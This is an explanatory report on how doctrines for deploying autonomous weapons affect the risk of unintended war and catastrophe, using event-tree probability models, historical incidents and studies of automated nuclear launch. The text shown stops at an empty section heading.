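# Escalation and catastrophe risk under different doctrines for deploying autonomous military AI

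## Deployment doctrines, escalation and catastrophe: what the terms mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have relied on a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a gunner to handle individually. More recently, some states have begun to make offensive weapons autonomous too. In February 2025, Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and strike targets with no operator in control, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

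One worry about autonomous weapons is that they could start or widen a war that no government wanted. This might begin with an ambiguous incident, meaning an event such as a sensor fault or a border crossing that a system or an officer could mistake for an attack. The outcome then depends partly on the machine and partly on the state's deployment doctrine. A deployment doctrine consists of the state's rules for where the weapon may fire, at what, and with how much human control, together with the intentions behind those rules. Researchers and officials have tried to assess how dangerous different doctrines are, sometimes numerically, but they often use the same words for different things.

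### Degrees of human control

Much of the debate takes its terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which governs such weapons in the US armed forces. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.) Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, so a homing missile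 that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous.

Most writers outside the Pentagon instead describe the human's place in a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop", supervised weapons with a human "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons with a human "out of the loop". The two sets of terms don't quite match, because the primer contrasts supervised weapons with lethal autonomous ones, while the directive counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. A ship's missile defence system that a sailor can switch off is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but may not be under other definitions.

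The boundary of "human in the loop" is also unclear. In the strict sense, the system cannot fire until a human approves the particular engagement. The directive is more permissive and lets an operator approve a group of targets for the weapon to engage. The group must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a given model. Just Security describes a case that the wording leaves unsettled. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected those targets.

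A weapon's class depends on how it is operated as well as on its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The drone's owners could change that arrangement with an order, perhaps during a crisis, and a rival would probably see no change in the aircraft. This is a good reason to estimate risk by doctrine, and to be wary of estimates based only on the number of machines.

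No internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons binds states. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums used no agreed definition. Government experts partly changed that in September, when they adopted a characterization by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Nearly 130 countries accepted the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator and with loss of life as the result.

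This is close to the American wording, with two differences that affect which systems count. The reference to loss of life arguably excludes a gun that only destroys missiles, which the Pentagon's definition would include. The word "capable" refers to what a system could do, regardless of what its owners allow, so the Altius might count even while a human approves every shot. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), adds that the word, read literally, could cover sensors and software whose output might feed into a targeting decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text, and the final version lost its references to predictability and reliability.

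The experts left the legal status of their text open, so states share a description but can still interpret it differently. A review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding* (News, 2026).

### Four doctrines

Four doctrines recur in arguments about escalation, and at least one published estimate gives each of them its own figure.

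| Doctrine | What it permits | Who may stop an engagement | What it asks of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive-only | Autonomous fire at incoming weapons or intruders, and no autonomous strikes | Often an operator, though the doctrine does not require one | To stay out of the defended zone and to believe that the system is only a shield |
| Supervised autonomy | Autonomous fire, in defence or attack, while a human watches | The supervising operator, if there is time | Nothing directly, though it works better if they leave time to think |
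| Competitive deployment | Autonomous strike systems on both sides, each side under pressure to be faster | Whoever each state keeps in place, with less and less time to act | To keep pace or accept a disadvantage |
| Unilateral breakout | An attempt by one state to gain or use a decisive military lead from AI | Only the state that makes the attempt | To be unable, or unwilling, to respond in time |

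The doctrines in the table differ in how much they depend on other states, so they don't form a scale from cautious to reckless. A state can adopt a defensive-only rule or a supervision rule on its own, whatever its neighbours do. Competitive deployment is a relation between states, so no government can enter or leave it entirely on its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A rival's officials can say the same with equal sincerity. Breakout is a move against rivals, and its success depends on what they fail to do, above all on whether they keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack.

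One state can therefore fall into two classes at once. The American directive, for example, normally requires approval from three senior officials before a new autonomous weapon is developed and again before it is fielded. It exempts supervised systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attack, provided that they fire at equipment and not at people. These exempt systems are both defensive and supervised. Dozens of militaries already use missile defences of this general sort, and their use is accepted, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. If the same state is also building strike drones because a rival is building them, it belongs under competitive deployment as well, even if every drone has a supervisor.

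The probabilities assigned to a list of scenarios should add up to one only if no two of the scenarios can occur together. "Supervised autonomy" and "competitive deployment" can occur together, so anyone estimating their probabilities this way would first have to redefine them, for instance as "supervised autonomy without a race" and "a race, with or without supervisors".

### Kinds of escalation

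*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study for the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on what each participant considers significant, one side can cross the other's threshold without noticing.

They distinguish three ways of crossing it. In deliberate escalation, the actor knows the line is there and means to cross it. Germany did so in February 1917, when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war.

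Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the actor does not realise that the act crosses a line the other side has drawn. In October 1950 American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea and drove towards the Chinese border. China had warned through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene, but American leaders thought it was bluffing, and Chinese troops entered the war that month. Escalation can therefore be inadvertent even when the other side has announced its line, if the actor does not believe the warning.

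Accidental escalation starts with an act that no responsible commander intended. On the night of 24 August 1940, German crews bombed central London against standing orders, probably because of a navigation error. The steps that followed were deliberate. British aircraft bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks the Luftwaffe had shifted its main effort to London.

Autonomous weapons can produce all three kinds of escalation, and the label depends on what the humans intended. For example, an air-defence battery near a disputed border might have orders to fire by itself at any military drone that crosses. If it shoots down a drone that the neighbour believed was over its own territory, the battery has worked as the commander wanted, and the escalation is inadvertent. If it mistakes an airliner for a drone, the escalation is accidental. Better sensors and more testing would help prevent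 the attack on the airliner but not the one on the drone, which involved no malfunction.

In a flash war, automated systems on both sides start the fighting and widen it before humans can intervene. Such a war may involve both kinds. One side's system could fire in error, and the other side's could then correctly follow its owners' rules for responding to what looked like an attack.

### An engagement, a war and a catastrophe

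Estimates of risk often conflate three distinct outcomes. The first is an unintended engagement, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's orders allow. The U.S. Department of Defense's stated goal is to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, not to eliminate them. A test programme built on that standard measures the rate of targeting mistakes. That rate does not measure the probability of war, because a battery can shoot down a friendly aircraft without any rival being involved, and two states can go to war even when every weapon on both sides works as intended.

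Many researchers use the Correlates of War project's definition of a war between states. The usual threshold in this academic dataset is 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, so a border clash that kills 300 soldiers does not count as a war, even if the governments involved call it one.

"Catastrophe" has no standard threshold. Here it means a war that kills at least a stated number of people, and this report gives the number each time because published studies differ widely. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) suggests that an event with 10 million deaths would qualify as a global catastrophe and one with 10,000 would not, but does not say where between them the threshold lies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) also uses 10 million deaths, in this case from nuclear weapons, and its median expert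 put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2045 at about 5%. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg, Zachary Jacobs and colleagues, sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is now some 800 million people, or eighty times the 10 million used in the nuclear study.

The forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected show how much a risk estimate depends on which outcome is being forecast. They asked the same people about two outcomes of nuclear war by 2100: a catastrophe in their sense, and human extinction, which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median expert gave 8% for catastrophe and 0.55% for extinction, about a fifteenfold difference. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, the medians were 4% and 0.074%, a more than fiftyfold difference. Because the same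 people answered both questions, these differences come from the definitions rather than from different views of the world. Comparing the superforecasters' 4% for catastrophe with the experts' 0.55% for extinction would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were more worried.

Past wars give a rough idea of how fast the probability falls as the threshold rises. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset studied battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that above about 7,000 deaths, the share of wars that kill at least *x* combatants falls roughly in proportion to *x* to the power of −0.53. Each tenfold rise in the threshold then cuts the share by a factor of about 3.4. Going from 10,000 to 10 million takes three such rises, so about one in 39 wars that kill at least 10,000 combatants would kill at least 10 million. This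 estimate extrapolates from few cases, since only the two world wars come near the top of the range, and almost all of the wars in the data involved no nuclear weapons.

A definition of catastrophe also needs to specify which kinds of death count. Lili Xia, Alan Robock, Kim Scherrer and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine that would follow an exchange of 100 small warheads between India and Pakistan. They estimated that 27 million people would die directly and that about 255 million could starve afterwards, as soot dimmed the sun and harvests failed. Other researchers dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The war would be a catastrophe under the 10-million threshold, but even with the full famine estimate it would fall well short of the threshold of a tenth of humanity.

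## Setting out the steps from an incident to a catastrophe

Most ambiguous incidents end without a shot, so estimating their danger requires an account of how one could escalate. Analysts can use an event tree, which sets out the steps from a first event to an outcome and gives each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The chain can end at any step, for example when an officer recognises a false alarm, so most branches are harmless. On the dangerous branch, one side misreads an ambiguous incident and responds with force, and the other side replies. If leaders then fail to stop the exchanges, a war follows, which may become a catastrophe.

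In the figures that follow, a war is a conflict that meets the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, and a catastrophe is a war that kills at least one million people. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) uses the same one-million threshold, but also requires the deaths to occur across several regions of the world within a few years.

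### What raises or lowers each step

The number of incidents in a year depends on how many armed systems the rivals operate close to each other and how tense their relations are. A defensive-only doctrine keeps the number down by limiting autonomous fire to the state's own bases, ships and borders, while competitive deployment sends strike drones towards the rival's. The number also depends on what counts as an incident. An analyst who counts every stray radar echo will get thousands a year, but an officer would mistake hardly any of them for an attack. The count and the probability of a misreading therefore have to use the same definition of an incident.

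A misreading becomes more likely when sensors are poor, when conditions differ from those in the software's training data, or when an enemy feeds the sensors false signals. An officer who expects an attack will also be quicker to see one. Another layer of automated checking does not always help. Maas and colleagues draw on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will inevitably have accidents. On this view, an added fail-safe can raise the overall risk by making the system harder to understand or encouraging operators to trust it too much.

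Doctrine affects the armed response most directly, because it determines how much control a human has before the weapon fires. Even a rule that a human must approve every shot makes an armed response less likely only to the extent that the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

Whether the other side retaliates depends on its losses and what it believes caused the attack. A government that accepts that the attack was a malfunction has a reason to hold back, but a state that had attacked on purpose would also claim a malfunction. If the victim's own weapons have standing orders to return fire, they do so before anyone considers the explanation, and a flash war can begin.

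To stop the exchanges, leaders need time, a way to talk to each other and the ability to recall weapons already launched. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that faster AI-enabled systems will probably leave less room for de-escalation. A supervisor who can cancel a single shot helps little at this stage unless someone can also halt the whole fleet.

### The arithmetic

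The probability that one incident leads to war is the product of the four steps between them:

p(war) = m × r × c × f

Here *m* is the probability of a misreading, given an incident; *r* is the probability of an armed response, given a misreading; *c* is the probability of a reply, given that response; and *f* is the probability that leaders fail to stop the exchanges, given the reply. Multiplying by *k*, the probability that such a war becomes a catastrophe, gives the per-incident risk of catastrophe:

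p(catastrophe) = p(war) × k

If *N* incidents occur in a year and each has the same independent risk *p*, the chance that none leads to the outcome is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two rivals have 20 incidents a year and the four steps have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The product is 0.0006, so each incident has a 0.06% chance of leading to war. Over the year, the risk of war is 1 − 0.9994^20, or about 1.2%. If one such war in twenty becomes a catastrophe, so that *k* is 0.05, the annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.06%. This matches the per-incident risk of war only because 20 × 0.05 equals 1.

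At such low probabilities, multiplying the per-incident risk by the number of incidents gives nearly the correct answer. The shortcut becomes inaccurate when the risk is higher. For twenty incidents at 10% each, it gives 200%, while the correct figure is 88%.

The annual risk of war is at least as high as the risk from any single incident that year, because if incident *i* leads to war, then at least one incident that year has led to war. The formula gives the same result when the incidents have different risks. The chance of no war is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). No factor exceeds one, so the product cannot exceed any single factor (1 − pᵢ), and the annual risk is therefore at least pᵢ. The first argument doesn't assume that incidents are independent, so it is a good check on published tables. If a table gives 3% per incident and 1% per year for a doctrine under which at least one such incident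 happens every year, one of the two figures is wrong.

The tree covers only wars that start from a misreading. Governments also start wars deliberately, and a doctrine that deters deliberate attack could reduce the total risk of war even if it raised the risk of war from a misreading.

### Changing one step at a time

Because the steps multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the per-incident risk. What distinguishes them is how far each can move.

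| Change to the illustration | War, per incident | War, per year | Catastrophe, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| Incidents rise from 20 to 100 a year | 0.06% | 5.8% | 0.30% |
| Misreading falls from 0.1 to 0.02 | 0.012% | 0.24% | 0.012% |
| Armed response rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| Reply falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.40% | 0.02% |
| Leaders' failure rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.30% | 5.8% | 0.30% |
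| Last step rises from 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 0.24% |

In practice, a change of doctrine usually affects several steps at once. If a state replaces crewed patrols with drones, for instance, incidents might rise to 100 a year while the probability of a reply falls to 0.1, since nobody dies when a drone is lost. The annual risk of war would then be 2.0%, higher than before, even though each incident would be less likely to lead to war.

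Errors in the four steps also multiply. If the true value of each step could be half or double the value in the illustration, the annual risk of war could be anywhere from 0.08% to 17.5%. A single figure for a doctrine, with no range, leaves out most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

### When incidents are not independent

The annual formula assumes that the outcome of each incident is independent of the others, which is doubtful for autonomous weapons. Batteries that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions, so one faulty update could cause a series of misreadings. Incidents also cluster in crises, when officers expect an attack and leaders find it harder to back down.

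If the average risk per incident stays the same, dependence of this kind lowers the chance that any given year contains a war. In the extreme case, either all 20 incidents would lead to war or none would, and the annual risk would be 0.06% instead of 1.2%. But an analyst who has studied only quiet years will not know the average. If one year in ten is a crisis year, in which the probability of a misreading rises to 0.3, of an armed response to 0.4 and of leaders' failure to 0.2, each incident in that year has a 0.72% chance of leading to war, and the annual risk is 13.5%. The average annual risk across all years is then 2.4%, double the figure for a quiet year, and crisis years account for more than half of it.

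If the analyst had started from the correct average of 0.126% per incident, the simple formula would have given 2.5%, which is nearly right. In this example, at least, the choice of years affects the result far more than the assumption of independence.

Steps within a single incident can also depend on each other. An analyst may find that supervisors reject 80% of false alarms in training and so set the probability of an armed response at 0.2. But the false alarms that fool the software may also fool the supervisor, who is often looking at the same sensor data. If supervisors let 60% of those through, the annual risk of war in the illustration rises from 1.2% to 3.5%.

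### From a war to a catastrophe

The last step is the hardest to estimate and accounts for most of the expected harm. Suppose that a limited war kills 10,000 people and a catastrophe kills exactly one million. In the illustration, limited wars then account for about 113 expected deaths a year and catastrophes for 600. If a catastrophe instead kills 27 million, the direct toll that Xia and colleagues modelled for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, catastrophes account for about 16,000 expected deaths a year.

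A war can pass one million deaths with or without nuclear weapons, so the last step has two parts:

k = u × a + (1 − u) × b

Here *u* is the probability that the war turns nuclear, *a* is the probability that a nuclear war kills a million people, and *b* is the probability that a non-nuclear war does. Setting *u* to 0.06, *a* to 0.6 and *b* to 0.015, which are again invented values, gives the 0.05 used in the illustration. Nuclear war accounts for nearly three quarters of that total.

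Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the probability of nuclear use:

- Software could make launch decisions or choose targets.
- A faster conflict could leave human leaders less time to decide.
- AI could fail in systems on which nuclear command depends, such as electricity grids.
- False or confusing information could mislead leaders.
- AI could help an attacker break into nuclear command systems.
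- Better surveillance could threaten the forces that a state needs for retaliation.

Only the first of these hands a nuclear decision to a machine. Several also give an opening to outsiders, which Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation: a third party deceives or hacks one nuclear state so that it attacks another. (They use "inadvertent" for nuclear use based on wrong information, a different sense from the unseen threshold in the RAND study.)

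### Shared systems, warnings and advice

A conventional attack can threaten nuclear forces because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives examples. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. If an attacker disabled an early-warning satellite to win a conventional battle, the victim might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to follow. An autonomous system that picks targets by their military value alone could make this kind of attack without anyone considering how the victim would interpret it. A list of forbidden targets would reduce the danger, provided that the attacker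 knows which targets have a nuclear role.

Leaders also rely more and more on decision-support software, which organises data, predicts events or recommends actions. Even when it recommends nothing, it can push them towards escalation, because its layout and wording affect how they see a threat. SIPRI notes that such software may be good at predicting where a missile will land, which follows from physics, but bad at judging what an enemy intends. In a crisis, the enemy's intentions are usually what matters. Leaders with a few minutes to decide will find it hard to challenge a confident answer, even if they understand how the system works.

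The danger of bad advice depends on nuclear posture. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so they can fire on warning of an attack before it lands. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover that an alarm is false. The number of people who must agree to a launch also differs. In France, Russia and the United States one leader decides, while China may require a collective decision. An estimate that treats the last step to catastrophe as the same for every pair of rivals misses these differences.

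### Threats to second-strike forces

A state may also use nuclear weapons early because it fears losing them. Cheap naval drones could follow its submarines, and better image analysis could find its mobile missile launchers. If its leaders believe that a rival could destroy most of these forces in a first attack, they have a reason to fire while they still can, and the rival has a reason to strike before they do. Even unarmed drones could add to this fear, since, as Maas and colleagues point out, their presence near nuclear forces could look like scouting for an attack. This could happen even if every sensor worked correctly, and more accurate drones would make it worse.

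Still, destroying nearly all of a state's launchers is much harder than finding some of them. An attacker would have to hit submarines, missile silos and several air bases at almost the same moment. SIPRI expects important parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive such an attack in the near term. It sees more danger for states with smaller and less varied arsenals, such as India, North Korea and Pakistan. The software is also hard to train because few images of mobile launchers exist.

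Beliefs about vulnerability can matter before the capability exists. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 names drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces leads to nuclear retaliation, but Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world and lost only a small part of it.

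### Automated launch

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was the nearest thing so far to an automated nuclear launch system. Once an operator switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), if it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A false radar warning would not have met these conditions, and the officer still had to act.

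The main argument for such a system is that it makes retaliation certain. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American advocates of the idea, argue that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave too little time for a human response. A rival that is sure of retaliation has less reason to strike first. The state that owns the system also has less reason to launch on a warning alone, since it can wait and still retaliate.

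Schwartz and Horowitz consider a more aggressive use of automation. An opponent may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The threat might be more convincing if a computer will carry it out regardless. Their preprint, which became *Delegating Destruction* (2026), tests this with three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Some then read that Putin had threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself. Others read that an AI system would launch the strike automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

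Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by 13 points, compared with the threat that Putin controlled. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

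The third experiment showed both versions to 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in either case, and saw no significantly greater risk of an accident from the automated threat. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that a computer-controlled threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. Their later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says that automated threats were more credible, without separating the public from the MPs, but the experiment did not find this for the MPs, whose views are closer to those of people who would decide.

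The scenario also included confirmation from Western intelligence that the system was on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. The experiments therefore show at most a modest incentive to automate, and they measure opinions about a threat, not how often such a system would fail.

The event tree gives some idea of how reliable the system would have to be. In the scenario, a false detection of a conventional attack leads straight to a nuclear launch, with no armed response, reply or failed negotiation first. If there were 20 incidents a year and every false launch led to a catastrophe, the system could misread no more than about one incident in 33,000 to keep the annual risk at 0.06%. The illustration assumed that it would misread one in ten.

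Governments have shown little interest in running this risk openly. Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that humans should control such decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds two technical obstacles, which are that no data from past nuclear wars exists to train such a system and that an enemy could manipulate its inputs. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says the Biden–Xi statement was easy to make, since leaders would hardly want to give up the decision anyway. If so, most of the nuclear risk lies in the other five routes, where a person still decides but may do so too hastily or on false information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*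 describes the human in the loop as necessary but insufficient.

### Mass casualties without nuclear weapons

Large drone swarms might also kill a million people directly. Maas and colleagues report a cost estimate by Anthony Aguirre, who assumes that a small anti-personnel drone costs $100 and that half of the drones kill someone. An attack that killed 100,000 people would need 200,000 drones and cost $40 million, half of it for delivery. At the same rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, roughly the price of eight American Minuteman III missiles with their warheads.

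On those figures, a state could afford a fleet of this size, although the researcher Alexey Turchin suggests that drones would have to cost less than a dollar each before such fleets became practical. Supply is a more serious constraint. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, compared with some five million consumer drones sold in 2020 alone. The military forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, where both armies have used far more attack drones than that, so it is a poor guide to what a state at war could build now.

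Delivery looks like the strongest objection. Very small drones have little range or carrying capacity, so someone would have to bring two million of them close to their victims and past any defences. Larger drones could carry explosives that kill many people each, but the supply of explosives would then limit the attack. A state able to organise all this could probably obtain other weapons that kill as many people more easily. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, though they leave open less-studied cases, such as drones that spread biological agents or a government that uses swarms against its own population.

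A longer war could kill a million people without any single attack killing that many. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which states program red lines into fleets of tens of millions of drones. Each violation triggers an excessive counterattack, which crosses another red line. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak, and the machines fight on until almost everyone is dead. This outcome would require enormous fleets, almost no human control over them, and leaders who fail to regain control even as their own populations die. The scenario includes no probabilities and is not evidence that this will happen.

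In the illustration, doubling *b*, the chance that a war without nuclear weapons kills a million people, raises the probability of the last step from 0.05 to about 0.064. Doubling the chance of nuclear use raises it to about 0.085. Swarms would have to become much more lethal, or far easier to deliver, to affect the total as much as a modest change in nuclear risk.

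## Estimating the steps from past incidents

The illustration used invented probabilities. An analyst can estimate some real ones from past incidents. The base rate for a step is the share of incidents reaching that step that went on to the next. It is hard to decide which incidents to count, and what to conclude when none of them led to war.

### Choosing which incidents to count

American missile-warning records show how much an estimate depends on its reference class, the group of cases counted. When one type of sensor reports a possible attack, officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft, hold a first conference to check the report. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm it, they hold a threat assessment conference. The final stage, in which the warning goes to the president, requires high confidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent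 Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives annual counts for 1977 to 1983 that total 999 first conferences and six threat assessment conferences, with no known case of the final stage.

None of the 999 alarms, including the six confirmed ones, led to a launch. With 95% confidence, 999 trials without a launch rule out any risk above 0.3% per alarm, while six trials rule out only a risk above 39%. Multiplying either figure by the number of alarms in the same class gives a sensible annual limit. Multiplying the 0.3% by the six confirmed alarms would understate the limit more than a hundredfold.

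Nuclear false alarms also provide no data on the later steps, since nobody has launched a missile in response to one. An analyst could estimate the probability of a reply from losses of unmanned aircraft, where one side did use force. Accidental missile launches are useful because the other side has to interpret a real weapon crossing its border. Each class of incident has its own bias. For example, an officer facing a nuclear alarm has a strong reason to wait, knowing that a mistaken launch could kill millions, and a government that loses a drone has no dead crew to avenge.

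### Where some well-known incidents stopped

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites reported five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) calls this the most famous near-accident involving automation. In the event tree, it counts as a case where the machine misread the signals and a human withheld the armed response. Barrett and colleagues place the alarm at roughly the level of an American threat assessment conference.

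Escalation stopped at the same step after the accidental launch of March 2022. An unarmed Indian missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and killed no one. India took two days to acknowledge the mistake, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, so the case is weak evidence of how Pakistan would have reacted during one.

Drone incidents have gone a step further. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and the two governments disagreed about whether it was in Iranian airspace. Donald Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people. In March 2023, according to the US military, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea. The drone's operators then brought it down in the water.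 Russia denied the contact. The United States protested and kept flying drones in the region.

In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and allied aircraft shot down several. Poland's allies disagreed about whether Russia had sent the drones there on purpose. Russia did not retaliate for the losses.

None of the three drone incidents led to an armed reply, but three cases are very few. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every probability of a reply as equally likely. After *n* cases with *k* replies, the average estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no replies in three cases, this average is 20%, and there is a 5% chance that the true probability is above 53%.

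Adding one more case raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. In February 2018 Israel shot down a drone that it identified as Iranian and bombed the drone's control site in Syria. Syrian air defences then brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel struck about a dozen more targets before the fighting stopped. The illustration's value of 30% is compatible with both lists, but so are values several times lower. An analyst who wants a narrower range needs to choose a rule for which incidents to include before looking at how they ended.

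### What quiet years can show

Analysts often have no past wars of the kind they are studying. If wars arrive at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so T years without a war exclude, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 40 years without a war, the limit is 7.5% a year. That is a high rate for a war, and the 40 years do not exclude a rate of 5%.

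The same record can also help to choose between two estimates. Suppose one analyst puts the annual risk of war at 0.5% and another puts it at 4.2%. A year without war is 0.995/0.958, or about 1.04, times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. After T such years, the evidence favours the lower estimate by that factor to the power of T.

| Years without war | Rates excluded by the rule of three | Odds favouring 0.5% over 4.2% |
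|---|---|---|
| 10 | Above 30% a year | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | Above 15% a year | 2.1 to 1 |
| 40 | Above 7.5% a year | 4.6 to 1 |
| 79 | Above 3.8% a year | 20 to 1 |

The evidence would therefore favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after about 79 years without war. Someone who began with good reasons to think the higher estimate ten times as likely as the lower one would then still give it a one-in-three chance.

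An estimate of a doctrine's risk should count only the years since the doctrine was adopted. Russia's V2U strike drone, for example, entered service only in 2025, during a war, so the quiet years before then occurred under a different doctrine. Counting incidents instead of years helps only if there are very many of them. To rule out a risk above the illustration's 0.06% per incident, an analyst would need 5,000 incidents without war, which would take 250 years at 20 incidents a year.

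A long peace doesn't show that the risk has fallen, either. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the years 1940 to 2003, when few large wars began, with simulated histories in which the underlying risk of war never changes. Most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as quiet. Under the same model, a century has a 43% chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. The risk may have fallen too recently to detect, but a low estimate needs support besides the absence of a third world war.

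### Hellman's estimate from one crisis

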